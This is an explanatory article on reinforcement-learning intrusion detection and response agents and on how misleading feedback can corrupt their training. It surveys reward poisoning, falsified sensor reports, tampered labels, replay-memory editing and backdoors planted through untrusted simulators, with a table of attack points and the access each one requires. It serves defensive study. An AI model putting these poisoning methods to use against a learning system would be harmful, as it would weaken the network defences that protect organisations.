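# Intrusion detection and response systems trained by reinforcement learning, and how misleading feedback corrupts them

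## What intrusion detection and reinforcement learning are

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or a network for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds them. Some systems also act on the alert, for example by cutting a machine off from the network. Since about 2000, researchers have built versions of both that learn by reinforcement learning. The system tries a verdict or a response, receives a score, and comes to favour whatever scored well, so designers don't have to specify the right answer to every attack in advance. But someone who can falsify the score, or the reports it is based on, can teach the system to rank a correct response below a wrong one.

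### Detection and response

The detector is the part of a security system that decides whether activity is malicious and raises alerts. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes four kinds of system by what they monitor. Network-based systems examine the traffic on part of a network. Host-based systems monitor the logs, running programs and file changes of a single machine. Two narrower kinds cover wireless traffic and unusual traffic flows.

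A signature-based detector compares each event with a list of known bad patterns. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives the example of an e-mail attachment called "freepics.exe". The method works well on known threats but badly on variants of them, so an attacker who renames the file "freepics2.exe" gets past the signature. An anomaly-based detector builds a profile of normal behaviour over days or weeks and raises an alert when activity departs from it. For example, if web traffic normally takes 13% of a network's bandwidth in working hours and one day takes far more, the detector alerts the administrator. This method can catch previously unseen attacks, but it also flags harmless activity, such as a large monthly file transfer that did not occur during the training period.

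Both kinds of detector make mistakes. A false positive is an alert about harmless activity, and a false negative is a missed attack. A detector that reports on the condition of machines gives an equivalent false reading when it reports a clean machine as compromised or a compromised one as clean. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. NIST notes that many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks, even though their analysts then spend more time checking false positives.

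Because attacks are rare, even a detector that seldom flags harmless activity can produce mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a small installation that produces a million audit records a day, about twenty of which come from two intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms are still false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to check the alarms at that point. A program that acted on every such alarm would nearly always be responding to harmless activity.

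An alert alone does not stop an attack. NIST calls software that detects intrusions and also tries to stop them an "intrusion prevention system". Such software can end the attacker's connection, block the account, reconfigure a firewall, patch a vulnerable machine, or remove an infected attachment from an e-mail and deliver the rest. A response agent is a program that chooses among actions like these based on what the detector reports. Detection errors do more harm when a response agent acts on them, because it may isolate a machine before any analyst has seen the report.

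### How reinforcement learning works

A response agent might protect one office workstation. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, which here is the detector's report of "clean" or "compromised". It then picks an *action*, either waiting or isolating the machine for one step while technicians clean it. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. It could be 0 for a step of normal work, −1 for a step in isolation, because the employee sits idle, and −10 for a step in which an intruder is active. The agent's *policy* is the rule it learns for which action to take in each state.

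Responses have consequences that arrive later, so the agent tries to maximise a running total and not just the next reward:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

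In security nobody usually knows those probabilities. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, give two reasons: networks are too complex to model exactly, and attackers hide what they do. Reinforcement learning gets round this by learning from experience alone. The best-known algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a Q-value for every pair of state and action, which is its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state. After every step it corrects one of these estimates:

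Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s is the state the agent was in, and a is the action it took.
- r is the reward it received, and s′ is the next state it saw.
- maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in that next state.
- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves.

The square bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which combines the reward just received with the best prospect from the next state. (Huang and colleagues write the rule with costs instead of rewards, so their version has a minimum in place of the maximum.)

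This example starts both Q-values for "compromised" at 0, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, and assumes that the detector is right and no new attack follows. The agent isolates the machine, receives −1 and next sees "clean", where the best Q-value is 0, so its estimate for isolating becomes 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. On another occasion it waits and receives −10. The next report is again "compromised", where the best Q-value is still 0, so the estimate for waiting drops to −2. When the agent waits a second time, the best Q-value is the −0.2 for isolating, and the estimate for waiting becomes −2 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0.18 + 2), or about −3.64. With enough repetition, the estimates settle at −1 for isolating and −10.9 for waiting, which is the loss of 10 now plus nine tenths of the loss from isolating a step later.

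Isolating therefore ranks first. The agent bases this ranking entirely on the rewards and next states it received, and has no other information about which response is correct.

An agent that always took its top-ranked action could miss a better one it had never tried, so it also has to explore. Under a common scheme called ε-greedy, it takes the top-ranked action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. On a live network, a random action might isolate a healthy server, which is a good reason to do early training in a simulator.

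A table of Q-values is enough for one workstation, but fifty machines, each reported as clean or compromised, already have more than 10¹⁵ possible states. A *deep Q-network* replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values from a description of the state, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar ones. Many systems add a *replay memory*, a store of past steps from which the learner draws batches. This makes training more stable and lets the learner use a single experience many times. Huang and colleagues point out that it also lets a defender learn from records of old security events. In *actor-critic* methods, an actor adjusts the policy directly, while a critic learns values and uses them to correct the actor.

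In the workstation example, the agent received the detector's report but not the machine's true condition. This is called *partial observability*, and it is normal in network defence. The agent cannot tell a compromised machine that the detector has missed from a clean one unless it keeps track of earlier reports or has another source to compare.

### Attacks on a system that learns

In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises malicious activity without changing what the detector has learned. By NIST's definition, the attacker changes the format or timing of the activity so that it looks different to the detector but does the same damage. Detectors trained by reinforcement learning are vulnerable to this too. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed a single small alteration that an attacker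 can add to many different traffic records to make such a detector misclassify them.

A training-time attack, also called a causative or poisoning attack, changes what the system learns. A simple form works on anomaly-based detectors that keep updating their profile of normal behaviour. The attacker starts with a little malicious activity and increases it so slowly that the detector adds it to the profile. NIST classifies this as evasion, but it fits better under training-time attacks because it changes the profile itself.

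An attacker can corrupt a reinforcement learning system through its feedback, which is everything the system learns from after it acts: the reward, the next reported state, and any labels that people supply later. Changing the reward while the system is learning is called *reward poisoning*, and the changed reward is a *false reward*. The attacker can also falsify the state reports or interfere with the commands that carry out the agent's actions.

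An attacker can corrupt a policy's learning for as long as the policy is being trained. If developers train the policy, test it and then freeze it, the attacker has to reach the simulator or the training data. In online learning, the policy keeps learning from live experience after deployment, so the attacker can corrupt its learning through the running network.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but, by Zhang and colleagues' definition, can still submit inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. An attacker who cannot see inside the target may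 train a surrogate model as a stand-in and use it to plan the attack.

An attacker's knowledge of a response agent doesn't determine what the attacker can change. Someone who can read every weight in the agent may still be unable to alter its rewards. An intruder on a monitored machine might distort that machine's reports while knowing nothing about the agent that learns from them. A test of an attack on feedback therefore has to specify both what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change. A result that assumes free control over the reward applies to a real network only if someone there could have that control.

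### Early detectors taught by reward

*Next Generation Intrusion Detection* (Cannady, 2000) described a detector that learned from the condition of the machine it protected. It was meant to learn new attacks without an administrator having to write a rule for each one or retrain a neural network from scratch, as was necessary at the time. The detector computed a feedback value s from measurements such as processor load, free memory and network load. This value ranged from 0 for a stopped machine to 1 for one working perfectly. The detector gave incoming traffic a probability of being an attack, and each update moved that probability towards 1 − s. It therefore learned to treat traffic that arrived when the machine was doing badly as likely hostile. The learning rate was also 1 − s, so the detector learned fastest when the machine was doing worst. The method is simpler than Q-learning, with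 no discounting and no choice among responses.

Cannady tested a prototype on simulated packet floods, which are meant to overwhelm a machine with traffic. Its error on ping floods began at about 98%, fell to 2.2% at the second presentation and ended below a millionth of one per cent. It then recognised a second kind of flood, which it had not yet been trained on, with an error of 2.2%. The simulation helps to explain these low errors, because the protected machine's condition got worse as the attack traffic increased, so the feedback was always right.

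Another of Cannady's experiments is relevant to false feedback, although Cannady did not design it for that purpose. Cannady gave the detector the same traffic fifty times, lowering the feedback by two percentage points each time, from perfect order to zero. The detector's estimate of the probability of an attack rose to match, with an average error of 1.24%. Cannady presented this as proof that the detector could adapt, and remarked that it would not be expected to happen in a real installation. But the feedback alone had reversed the detector's verdict on unchanged traffic, so an attacker who could falsify the feedback might do the same.

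The system in Cannady's dissertation, *An Adaptive Neural Network Approach to Intrusion Detection and Response* (2000), both detected attacks and acted to limit the damage, again in a simulated network. Others soon applied reinforcement learning to the audit logs of single machines. Novokhodko, Wunsch and Dagli (2001), in *Adaptive critic design for computer intrusion detection system*, chose it to reduce false alarms and because the logs do not show exactly when an attack takes place. Draelos et al. (2002), in *Adaptive Critic Designs for Host-Based Intrusion Detection*, reported that this kind of detector could learn to tell clean data from attack data. Zhang and colleagues date the idea to 2005, at least five years after it first appeared.

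Xu and Xie's detector monitored system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Servin, 2009) reports that the detector learned values for short sequences of calls, with a reward of −1 for normal activity and +1 for an attack. Xu and Xie trained it offline on stored examples. The reward simply restated each example's label, so the reward's accuracy depended on whoever had labelled the data.

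Servin's own system, the subject of a doctoral thesis at York under Daniel Kudenko, used many cooperating agents to detect flooding attacks that come from many machines at once, which a single sensor can observe only in part. Sensor agents each monitored part of the network and sent short signals to a decision agent, which could pass its own signal up to a higher one, until the agent at the top decided whether to alert the operator. The signals had no preset meaning. The agents learned how to use them from a shared reward, which was positive when the final decision was right and negative when it was wrong, so one wrong reward would have mistrained the whole hierarchy at once.

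Because an alert does not itself change the network, Servin left the next state out of the update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r − Q(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning rule with γ set to 0, which makes each Q-value a running average of the rewards received. In simulated networks, the learned system did better than a simple hand-coded detector of known attack patterns and slightly worse than a hand-coded detector that combined known patterns with anomaly detection. Servin argued that the advantage of learning was that it did not need a designer with deep prior knowledge of the network.

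## How these systems learn which alerts and responses are right

Servin's detectors learned from one reward at a time without estimating what would follow, and newer detectors still do. Response agents need to account for later consequences, because isolating a machine changes what the attacker and the employees can do next. Some choose among many actions on many machines, while others learn only when to take the next action on a fixed list. These designs compute the reward from different information, so what an attacker would have to falsify to corrupt it depends on the design.

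### Detecting attacks in labelled traffic

The detector that Maliha and Atiquzzaman describe in *Q-ID* (2025) learned from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of about 2.8 million traffic records from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Each record summarises one exchange between two machines through features such as its duration, its packet sizes and the bytes sent per second. A label marks the record as harmless or names one of 14 types of attack. Training is a guessing game with four steps:

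1. The training program draws a record, whose features are the state.
2. A neural network computes a Q-value for every possible label. The detector picks the label with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one.
3. The program compares this verdict with the label in the dataset. According to the paper's abstract, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The method section uses 1 and 0 instead, which ranks the labels in the same order.
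4. The program moves the Q-value of the chosen label towards the reward.

The verdict has no effect on which record comes next, so Maliha and Atiquzzaman set the discount factor γ to 0 by default, as Servin had done. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Q-value of a label then settles near the probability that the label is correct for that kind of traffic. Supervised learning, which trains a program on examples with the right answers attached, estimates the same probability. The main difference is that after a wrong guess, the reinforcement learner finds out only that the guess was wrong, not what the right answer was.

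Maliha and Atiquzzaman removed even that difference by training on both signals at once. Their program minimises the sum of two errors:

−log π(y | s) + λ [ r − Q(s, a) ]²

- π(y | s) is the probability that the network gives to the true label y, so the first term is the usual supervised error.
- The second term is the gap between the reward r and the Q-value of the chosen label, squared.
- λ sets how much the second term counts.

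The finished detector correctly labelled 99.3% of the records held back for testing, compared with 99.0% for the best competitor without reinforcement learning. Accuracy overstates how good any detector is on this dataset, because 83% of the records are harmless and a program that never raised an alert would score 83%. Macro recall is a fairer measure. It averages the share of each class that the detector identifies, so rare attacks count as much as common ones. The detector's macro recall was 0.994 and the competitor's was 0.986.

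Very little of this performance came from the reward. With λ set to 0, which leaves only supervised learning, accuracy was still 98.8% and macro recall was 0.984. These figures are averages over three training runs, without confidence intervals, so I would not read much into differences of a few tenths of a percentage point.

Maliha and Atiquzzaman also say the detector can adapt to unseen attacks, but they report no test that kept a type of attack out of the training data. Some types barely appear in that data, such as Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software, which has only 11 records. A detector trained on a fixed dataset cannot learn about anything newer until someone supplies more labelled traffic.

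### Choosing responses across a network

A response agent for a whole network has no list of right answers to learn from, so it usually learns by playing through thousands of attacks in a simulator, often called a cyber gym. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists. A "blue" agent defends the network, a "red" agent attacks it using a fixed strategy, and in some simulators "green" agents imitate ordinary users. The blue agent receives only partial information about the machines.

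Yawning Titan, one of the simpler training environments, represents a network as points joined by lines. The agent can isolate a machine, reconnect it, restore it to a clean state, make it less vulnerable, scan the network or set up a decoy. Researchers in Melbourne built a different agent that can move a critical server to another machine.

The reward in such a gym generally has three parts:

reward = value of the services kept − losses from compromised machines − cost of the action

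Without the first and last parts, an agent could score well by isolating everything. Hicks and colleagues give sample values of −2 for a compromised machine, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Suppose a machine is compromised with probability p, and restoring it takes effect before the gym computes the reward. Waiting scores 0.1 − 2p on average and restoring scores −1, so over a single step restoring scores higher only if p is above 0.55. But a compromise lasts until someone removes it, so waiting risks another −2 at every later step. An agent that takes later steps into account therefore learns to restore at a lower probability of compromise.

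Designers choose the reward values by judgement. In Yawning Titan's own reward, the agent loses 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring one, gains 0.5 for doing nothing, and gets 0 for reconnecting a machine. Once more than 30% of the machines are compromised, it also loses 1 point for each compromised machine. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, call the values arbitrary and note that nobody has clearly justified them.

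CAGE, the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, is a series of public challenges with a more detailed network. Its second edition, CAGE 2, has 13 machines divided among a user, an enterprise and an operational subnet. The attacker starts on a user machine and tries to reach a server in the operational subnet. The agent sees four bits of information about each machine and can choose from 145 actions, including analysing a machine, removing an intruder's programs, restoring the machine and placing decoys. The agent's reward falls by 0.1 per step for each compromised user machine and by 1 per step for each compromised enterprise machine. It also falls by 1 when the agent restores any machine and by 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server.

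Many of these agents learn by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. After each batch of steps, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic expected and lowers the probability of the others. A false reward would change the critic's estimate, which would in turn change the policy.

Hicks and colleagues think that getting reinforcement learning agents onto real networks depends less on the learning algorithm than on how faithfully the simulator copies a network and how designers translate defence into states, actions and rewards. An agent can learn to exploit a quirk of its simulator and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. If the simulator has no ordinary users, the agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that disrupt normal traffic.

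### Learning when to act

A response agent becomes much simpler if its designers fix the order of the responses and it learns only when to take them. Hammar and Stadler took this approach in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021). Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to take a decisive step, such as accepting an offer for a house when a better one may follow. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), their fuller treatment, allows several such steps in a row.

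Hammar and Stadler worked with two copies of a company network. The first was an emulation, in which real server software, clients and attacks ran in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments that share one operating system. They used it to measure how many alerts and login attempts occurred in 21,000 intervals of 30 seconds, with and without an intrusion. The agent learned in the second copy, a fast simulation that drew its alert counts from those measurements. This work grew into a platform called the Cyber Security Learning Environment (CSLE).

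After each interval, the agent reads the number of severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts. It then either continues or takes the next response on its list. The first response revokes all user certificates, the second drops traffic from addresses the detector has flagged, and the third blocks all outside access, which ends both the attack and the service.

The agent cannot see whether an intrusion is under way, so it keeps a *belief*, b, which is the probability of an intrusion given everything observed so far. In the model, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in each interval. The agent first allows for that chance and then weighs the new counts, o:

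m = b + 0.01 (1 − b)

b′ = f(o | 1) m / [ f(o | 1) m + f(o | 0) (1 − m) ]

Here f(o | 1) is the probability of seeing such counts during an intrusion, and f(o | 0) is the probability of seeing them without one. Suppose the belief starts at 0 and the counts are ten times more likely during an intrusion. The belief rises to about 9% after one interval, 53% after two and 92% after three. A quiet interval, with counts ten times more likely when there is no intrusion, brings it back to about 54%. A single burst of false alerts therefore raises the belief only a little, but a sustained one can bring it close to certainty.

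Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is a set of thresholds on this belief. With *l* responses left, the agent should act when

b ≥ α_l, where α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L

and L is the total number of responses. The agent therefore needs the most certainty before its last and most disruptive response. When there is more than one response, the proof requires that higher counts point more strongly to an intrusion, which the measurements roughly bore out.

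The reward in this model is 1 for each interval of service and −10/L for each interval of intrusion. Acting during an intrusion earns 50/(4*l*), and acting without one earns nothing. If only one response is available, acting earns more immediately once the believed probability of an intrusion exceeds about 4%. The best threshold is higher because an early response ends the episode, losing the reward for later service and the chance to stop a real intrusion.

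The policy consists only of thresholds, so the agent learns at most three numbers. The learning algorithm shifts all of them slightly in a random direction, runs one simulated episode with that shift and another with the opposite shift, and moves the thresholds towards whichever received the higher reward. After 10,000 training episodes, the agent stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely acted before one had begun. It received a higher reward than a policy that responded to any alert, and a higher reward than Snort, a widely used detection program, set to drop suspicious traffic. It did less well against attackers who avoided noisy scans and password guessing, because their alert counts mostly overlapped with normal ones.

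The simulator can compute the exact reward because it tracks whether an intrusion is happening. Hammar and Stadler point out that nobody can compute it once the policy runs on a real network. An agent that kept learning there would need a substitute for the true reward.

These attackers followed a fixed script. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, Hammar and Stadler (2023) let the attacker learn too, choosing when to start an intrusion and when to abandon it. They assumed the attacker sees everything the defender sees and knows the defender's past actions. The defender now had seven responses to choose from. The two sides trained against each other repeatedly, each learning to counter the other's earlier strategies.

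Intrusions lasted 2 intervals on average under the learned defence, compared with 3 under Snort. The policy that responded to any alert kept intrusions close to 0 intervals, but only by using up its responses before the attack and blocking nearly all traffic. Snort blocked slightly fewer legitimate clients than the learned policy. In the computed solution, the attacker did best when the defender's belief was around 25%, which is high enough for real doubt but too low to trigger every response.

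### An agent for an industrial network

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) extended the work at KTH to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The emulated plant has two water tanks, each run by an industrial controller. Staff supervise the controllers from two display stations and an engineering workstation. The attacker already has access to the office network and tries to take over one of these three machines to tamper with the tanks.

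Unlike the agents with a fixed list, this one chooses what to do as well as when. It can do nothing, reset any one of the three supervisory machines, reset either tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, changes its address and replaces its login credentials, which shuts the attacker out but can interrupt production. Le and Stadler score the agent by costs, which it tries to keep low:

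| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Supervisory machine scanned by the attacker | 0.2 per interval |
| Supervisory machine broken into | 1.5 per interval |
| Supervisory machine searched for ways to control the tanks | 3.5 per interval |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per interval |
| Reset of a supervisory machine | 2 |
| Reset of a tank process | 3 |

The agent sees only six packet counts for each 30-second interval: one for traffic between the subnets, three for traffic between the office network and each supervisory machine, and two for traffic between the supervisory subnet and each controller. Normal work also changes these counts, so Le and Stadler had to measure how an attack affects them. They ran the emulated plant for 40,000 intervals, or about 14 days.

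Even that was too little to estimate how traffic depends on every combination of plant state and defensive action, which would have taken about 100 million measurements. Le and Stadler therefore assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time.

Computing an exact probability for each of thousands of possible states was also too slow, so the agent keeps 500 guesses, each a complete description of how far the attacker has got. This technique is called a *particle filter*. In each interval, the agent updates every guess using a model of what the attacker and the defender do, then favours the guesses that fit the new packet counts. If the engineering workstation has been broken into in 300 of the 500 guesses, the agent treats the probability of that as 60%. A policy trained by PPO receives these probabilities and picks the action.

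Training took about an hour in simulation on a laptop processor. Le and Stadler then tested the policy in the emulated plant for 20 episodes against each of three attackers. One attacker headed straight for the tanks, one explored first, and one avoided machines that the defender had recently reset. Against all three, the agent with 500 guesses had lower costs than two versions that received raw packet counts, one from the latest interval and one from the latest four. It performed almost as well as an ideal agent that was given the true state. In simulation, it beat a simpler rule that reset a component when its expected cost passed a threshold, but Le and Stadler did not test that rule in the emulated plant.

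They present these results as plots and give no cost figures in the text, so there is no exact figure for "close". Costs were higher in the emulated plant than in the simulation, which they expected because the agent had trained on a simplified model.

The agent's strongest result also depends on information about how the attacker behaves. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the model that moves the 500 guesses forward includes a description of this behavior. Le and Stadler trained and tested the agent on the same three attacker strategies, and did not study how it performs against other attacks or in other plants. Against an unfamiliar attacker, the guesses could settle on the wrong state even if every packet count were accurate. Le and Stadler also left for future work the question of operational safety, which would limit when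 an agent may reset a running process.

### Dense and sparse rewards

The cost table for the water plant is a *dense* reward, which scores the agent at nearly every step for many conditions and actions. A *sparse* reward scores only a few outcomes. Dense rewards usually speed up learning because they give the agent more guidance, but each number is another judgement the designer can get wrong.

Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds in Yawning Titan and in a faster version of CAGE 2. To score agents trained on different rewards by the same measure, they counted the compromised machines at each step and took the highest number reached. This count includes machines that the attacker compromises and the agent restores within the same step, which ordinary rewards miss. They trained each kind of agent 25 times in each setting and tested every trained policy over 1,000 episodes.

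The table gives the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines. The last column covers the worst 5% of results in CAGE 2.

| Reward | Rule in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan | CAGE 2 | CAGE 2, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive and negative | +1 if none is, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
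| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense | −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense with action costs | the same, plus a cost for most actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In CAGE 2, the sparse positive reward also required the attacker to be confined to the user subnet, and the sparse negative reward applied when the attacker disrupted the operational server. The dense reward was the one that came with the challenge.

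The two rewards with a positive part have a large advantage in Yawning Titan. On the 50-machine network, with the attacker moving first in each step, all 25 agents trained on either of these rewards found the best possible policy, while none of the agents trained on dense rewards did. When the order of moves was random, every kind of agent did much worse.

The sparse positive reward works partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent receives the reward early and often. The sparse negative reward teaches the agent less as it improves, because the network is then hardly ever fully compromised and the agent has almost nothing left to learn from. Bates and colleagues also tested whether the reward had to be positive by subtracting 1 from every sparse positive reward. On a ten-machine network, the agents did about as well as before.

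The CAGE 2 results are less clear. The averages, 1.29 and 1.41, differ little, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of cases, the sparse agents did worse than the dense ones. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for agents trained on the challenge's own reward, but they kept the attacker out of the enterprise subnet far more effectively. Which defence is better depends on how much the server matters, and a measure that counts every machine equally doesn't account for that.

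A dense reward can mislead agents about which machines to restore. In CAGE 2, the dense reward penalizes restoring a machine as much as leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps. Agents trained on it restored enterprise machines about 57 times per episode and user machines only 16 times, although the attacker has to pass through the user machines first. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored user machines 63 times and enterprise machines 3 times. They also restored fewer machines overall, even though they faced no penalty for restoring.

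Bates and colleagues used only accurate rewards in these experiments, so their results do not show whether sparse or dense rewards are harder to corrupt. False readings would probably affect the two differently. If one clean machine out of 50 appeared compromised, the sparse positive reward for that step would fall from 1 to 0, while the dense reward would fall by 1 on a scale that runs down to −50.

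### Rewards shaped by a language model

Designers can also add small extra rewards to guide an agent towards useful actions, which is called *reward shaping*. Careless additions can change which policy is best. One safe method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state a value Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from terms for the first and last states:

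γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

If Φ is 0 at the end, the total depends only on the episode's starting state, which the agent cannot change, so the best policy stays the same.

*Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to supply the extra rewards. It keeps the gym's own reward, whereas other researchers have had language models write the whole reward function as code. Whenever a compromise spreads to a new machine, the training program stores a summary of the situation. At regular intervals it sends up to 20 recent summaries to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends a response for each affected machine. If the agent's own choice matches the recommendation, the program adds 0.01 to the reward, and less for related responses. The language model never chooses an action, and the finished agent runs without it.

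Martinez and colleagues tested this in the first two CAGE challenges against two attackers, one heading straight for the operational server and one sweeping through the subnets. The guided agents learned faster. Against the direct attacker in CAGE 2, they scored −61.3 after 100,000 training steps, compared with −89.7 for PPO alone. After 300,000 steps, they still had the best average in all four settings. Against the sweeping attacker, they were well ahead in CAGE 1 (−9.7 versus −27.7) but only slightly ahead in CAGE 2 (−28.6 versus −30.4). Some of the advantage may disappear with longer training, such as the 2.5 million steps Bates and colleagues used for their CAGE 2 agents.

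The bonus does not follow the potential-based formula, and Martinez and colleagues do not claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged. They rely on its small size, since one bad recommendation can add at most 0.01 to any single reward. If the model's advice omits a newly affected machine, a fixed rule in the program gives the full bonus for restoring it.

The summaries sent to the language model come from the same telemetry that itemizes the gym's reward. On a real network, a false report of a spreading compromise could therefore both lower the ordinary reward and earn the agent a bonus for restoring a healthy machine.

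## Where the feedback comes from and who can falsify it

Software computes both the reward and the language model's bonus from reports about the network. These reports can include the detector's alerts, measurements of how well services are running, analysts' verdicts on earlier alerts and, during training, a simulator's record of what happened.

A live network has no record of which machines are actually compromised. Specialists at a workshop summarised by Hicks and colleagues called observations taken directly from such a record "magic". A reward computed on a live network needs other evidence of compromise, and the detector's report may be the only evidence available.

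False readings can do more harm on a live network than in most gyms. If a gym computes the reward from the true state, a false reading misleads the agent about the state, but the reward stays correct and the agent can still learn from it. If a live network uses the same report for both the state and the reward, one false reading corrupts both. They then agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

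### From the sensor to the learning update

The earlier office workstation example shows how a reward reaches the agent. Suppose the agent now learns on the live network with the same rewards, and an intruder starts a program on the workstation while the agent is waiting.

1. A sensor, here a monitoring program on the workstation, records the new program.
2. The workstation sends this record to a central log.
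3. The detector reads the log and reports "compromised". In some designs, an analyst later confirms or overturns the report, and this verdict becomes a label.
4. The reward program combines the report or label with the agent's action and computes a reward of −10, the score for an active intruder.
5. The learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in its replay memory.
6. The learner draws this step from the memory, perhaps several times, and updates its Q-values.

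An intruder who stops the sensor from recording the program changes the reward from −10 to 0, even though every later step works as designed. Deleting the log entry, reversing the analyst's verdict, editing the reward rule or changing the stored step would have the same effect. An attacker can also make a healthy workstation appear compromised, so the agent loses 10 points for correctly leaving it alone.

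The agent's commands are another weak point. If an attacker blocks the command to isolate the workstation, the agent still records that it chose isolation and then receives reports of an active intruder. The reports are true, but the agent links them to an action that never took effect. Huang and colleagues note a lack of research on attacks against commands. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists the environment and the policy itself as targets of attack.

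The table shows what access an attacker needs at each point. The last column gives rough judgements, not measured frequencies.

| Point of attack | Access needed | How plausible the access is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on a machine | Administrator rights on that machine | High after an ordinary intrusion, but only for that machine |
| Log | Write access to the log, or control of the connection to it | Moderate, and lower if the log is on a well-protected server |
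| Analyst's label | The analyst's account, or just activity that misleads the analyst | Low for the account, high for misleading activity |
| Label in a dataset | A chance to edit or contribute records before training | Moderate for public or shared data, low for private data |
| Reward calculation | Control of the program that computes the reward | Low |
| Stored experience | Write access to the replay memory or to saved records | Low for a running program's memory, higher for saved files |
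| Simulator | A chance to change its code or supply part of it | Moderate if developers use outside code |

### What different attackers can change

Much of the theory of reward poisoning assumes an attacker who can write directly to the learner's data. In an attack by Huang and Zhu, which Huang and colleagues review, the attacker knows almost everything about the learning process and can change the cost signal in certain states. In another, by Ma and colleagues, the attacker knows the learning algorithm, has the stored training data and can change any reward in it.

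Research on backdoors has made similar assumptions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later sets off with a chosen signal. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) calls earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning "unrealistically invasive", because they require complete control of the training process or direct access to the training computer's memory.

An attacker with that much access to a response agent could switch it off or replace its policy. The attacker might still choose to corrupt the reward, because the agent would keep its bad ranking after the attacker lost access, and its mistakes might look like the result of poor training. Experiments that assume this access can measure how much damage false rewards do, but they can't show whether a real attacker could deliver them.

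If machines report their own status, an intruder who controls a few of them can falsify the reward without access to the learner. Suppose 3 machines out of 50 are compromised and the intruder makes all three report that they are clean. A dense reward of −1 for each compromised machine rises from −3 to 0, and a sparse reward of +1 for a clean network rises from 0 to 1. Under either rule, the agent receives the highest possible reward for whatever it did during the intrusion.

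The intruder cannot rewrite reports from the other 47 machines, and a sensor elsewhere on the network may still record the intruder's traffic. Hicks and colleagues note that FARLAND, an early training environment for network defence, includes an attacker that manipulates what the defender observes as well as trying to break in.

Someone who controls only their own traffic can influence what accurate sensors measure, even though they cannot rewrite any report. Hammar and Stadler's agent counts alerts and login attempts, and anyone who can reach the servers can raise both counts by scanning for weaknesses and guessing passwords. An attacker who overloaded the machine that Cannady's detector protected could have lowered the feedback for harmless traffic arriving at the same time.

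Attackers can influence analysts' verdicts in a similar way. Huang and colleagues describe a system that learns how often to highlight alerts for a human operator, who classifies each highlighted attack as real, a feint or unknown. The system learns from costs based on these judgements, so an attacker who overwhelms the operator with feints also degrades the feedback.

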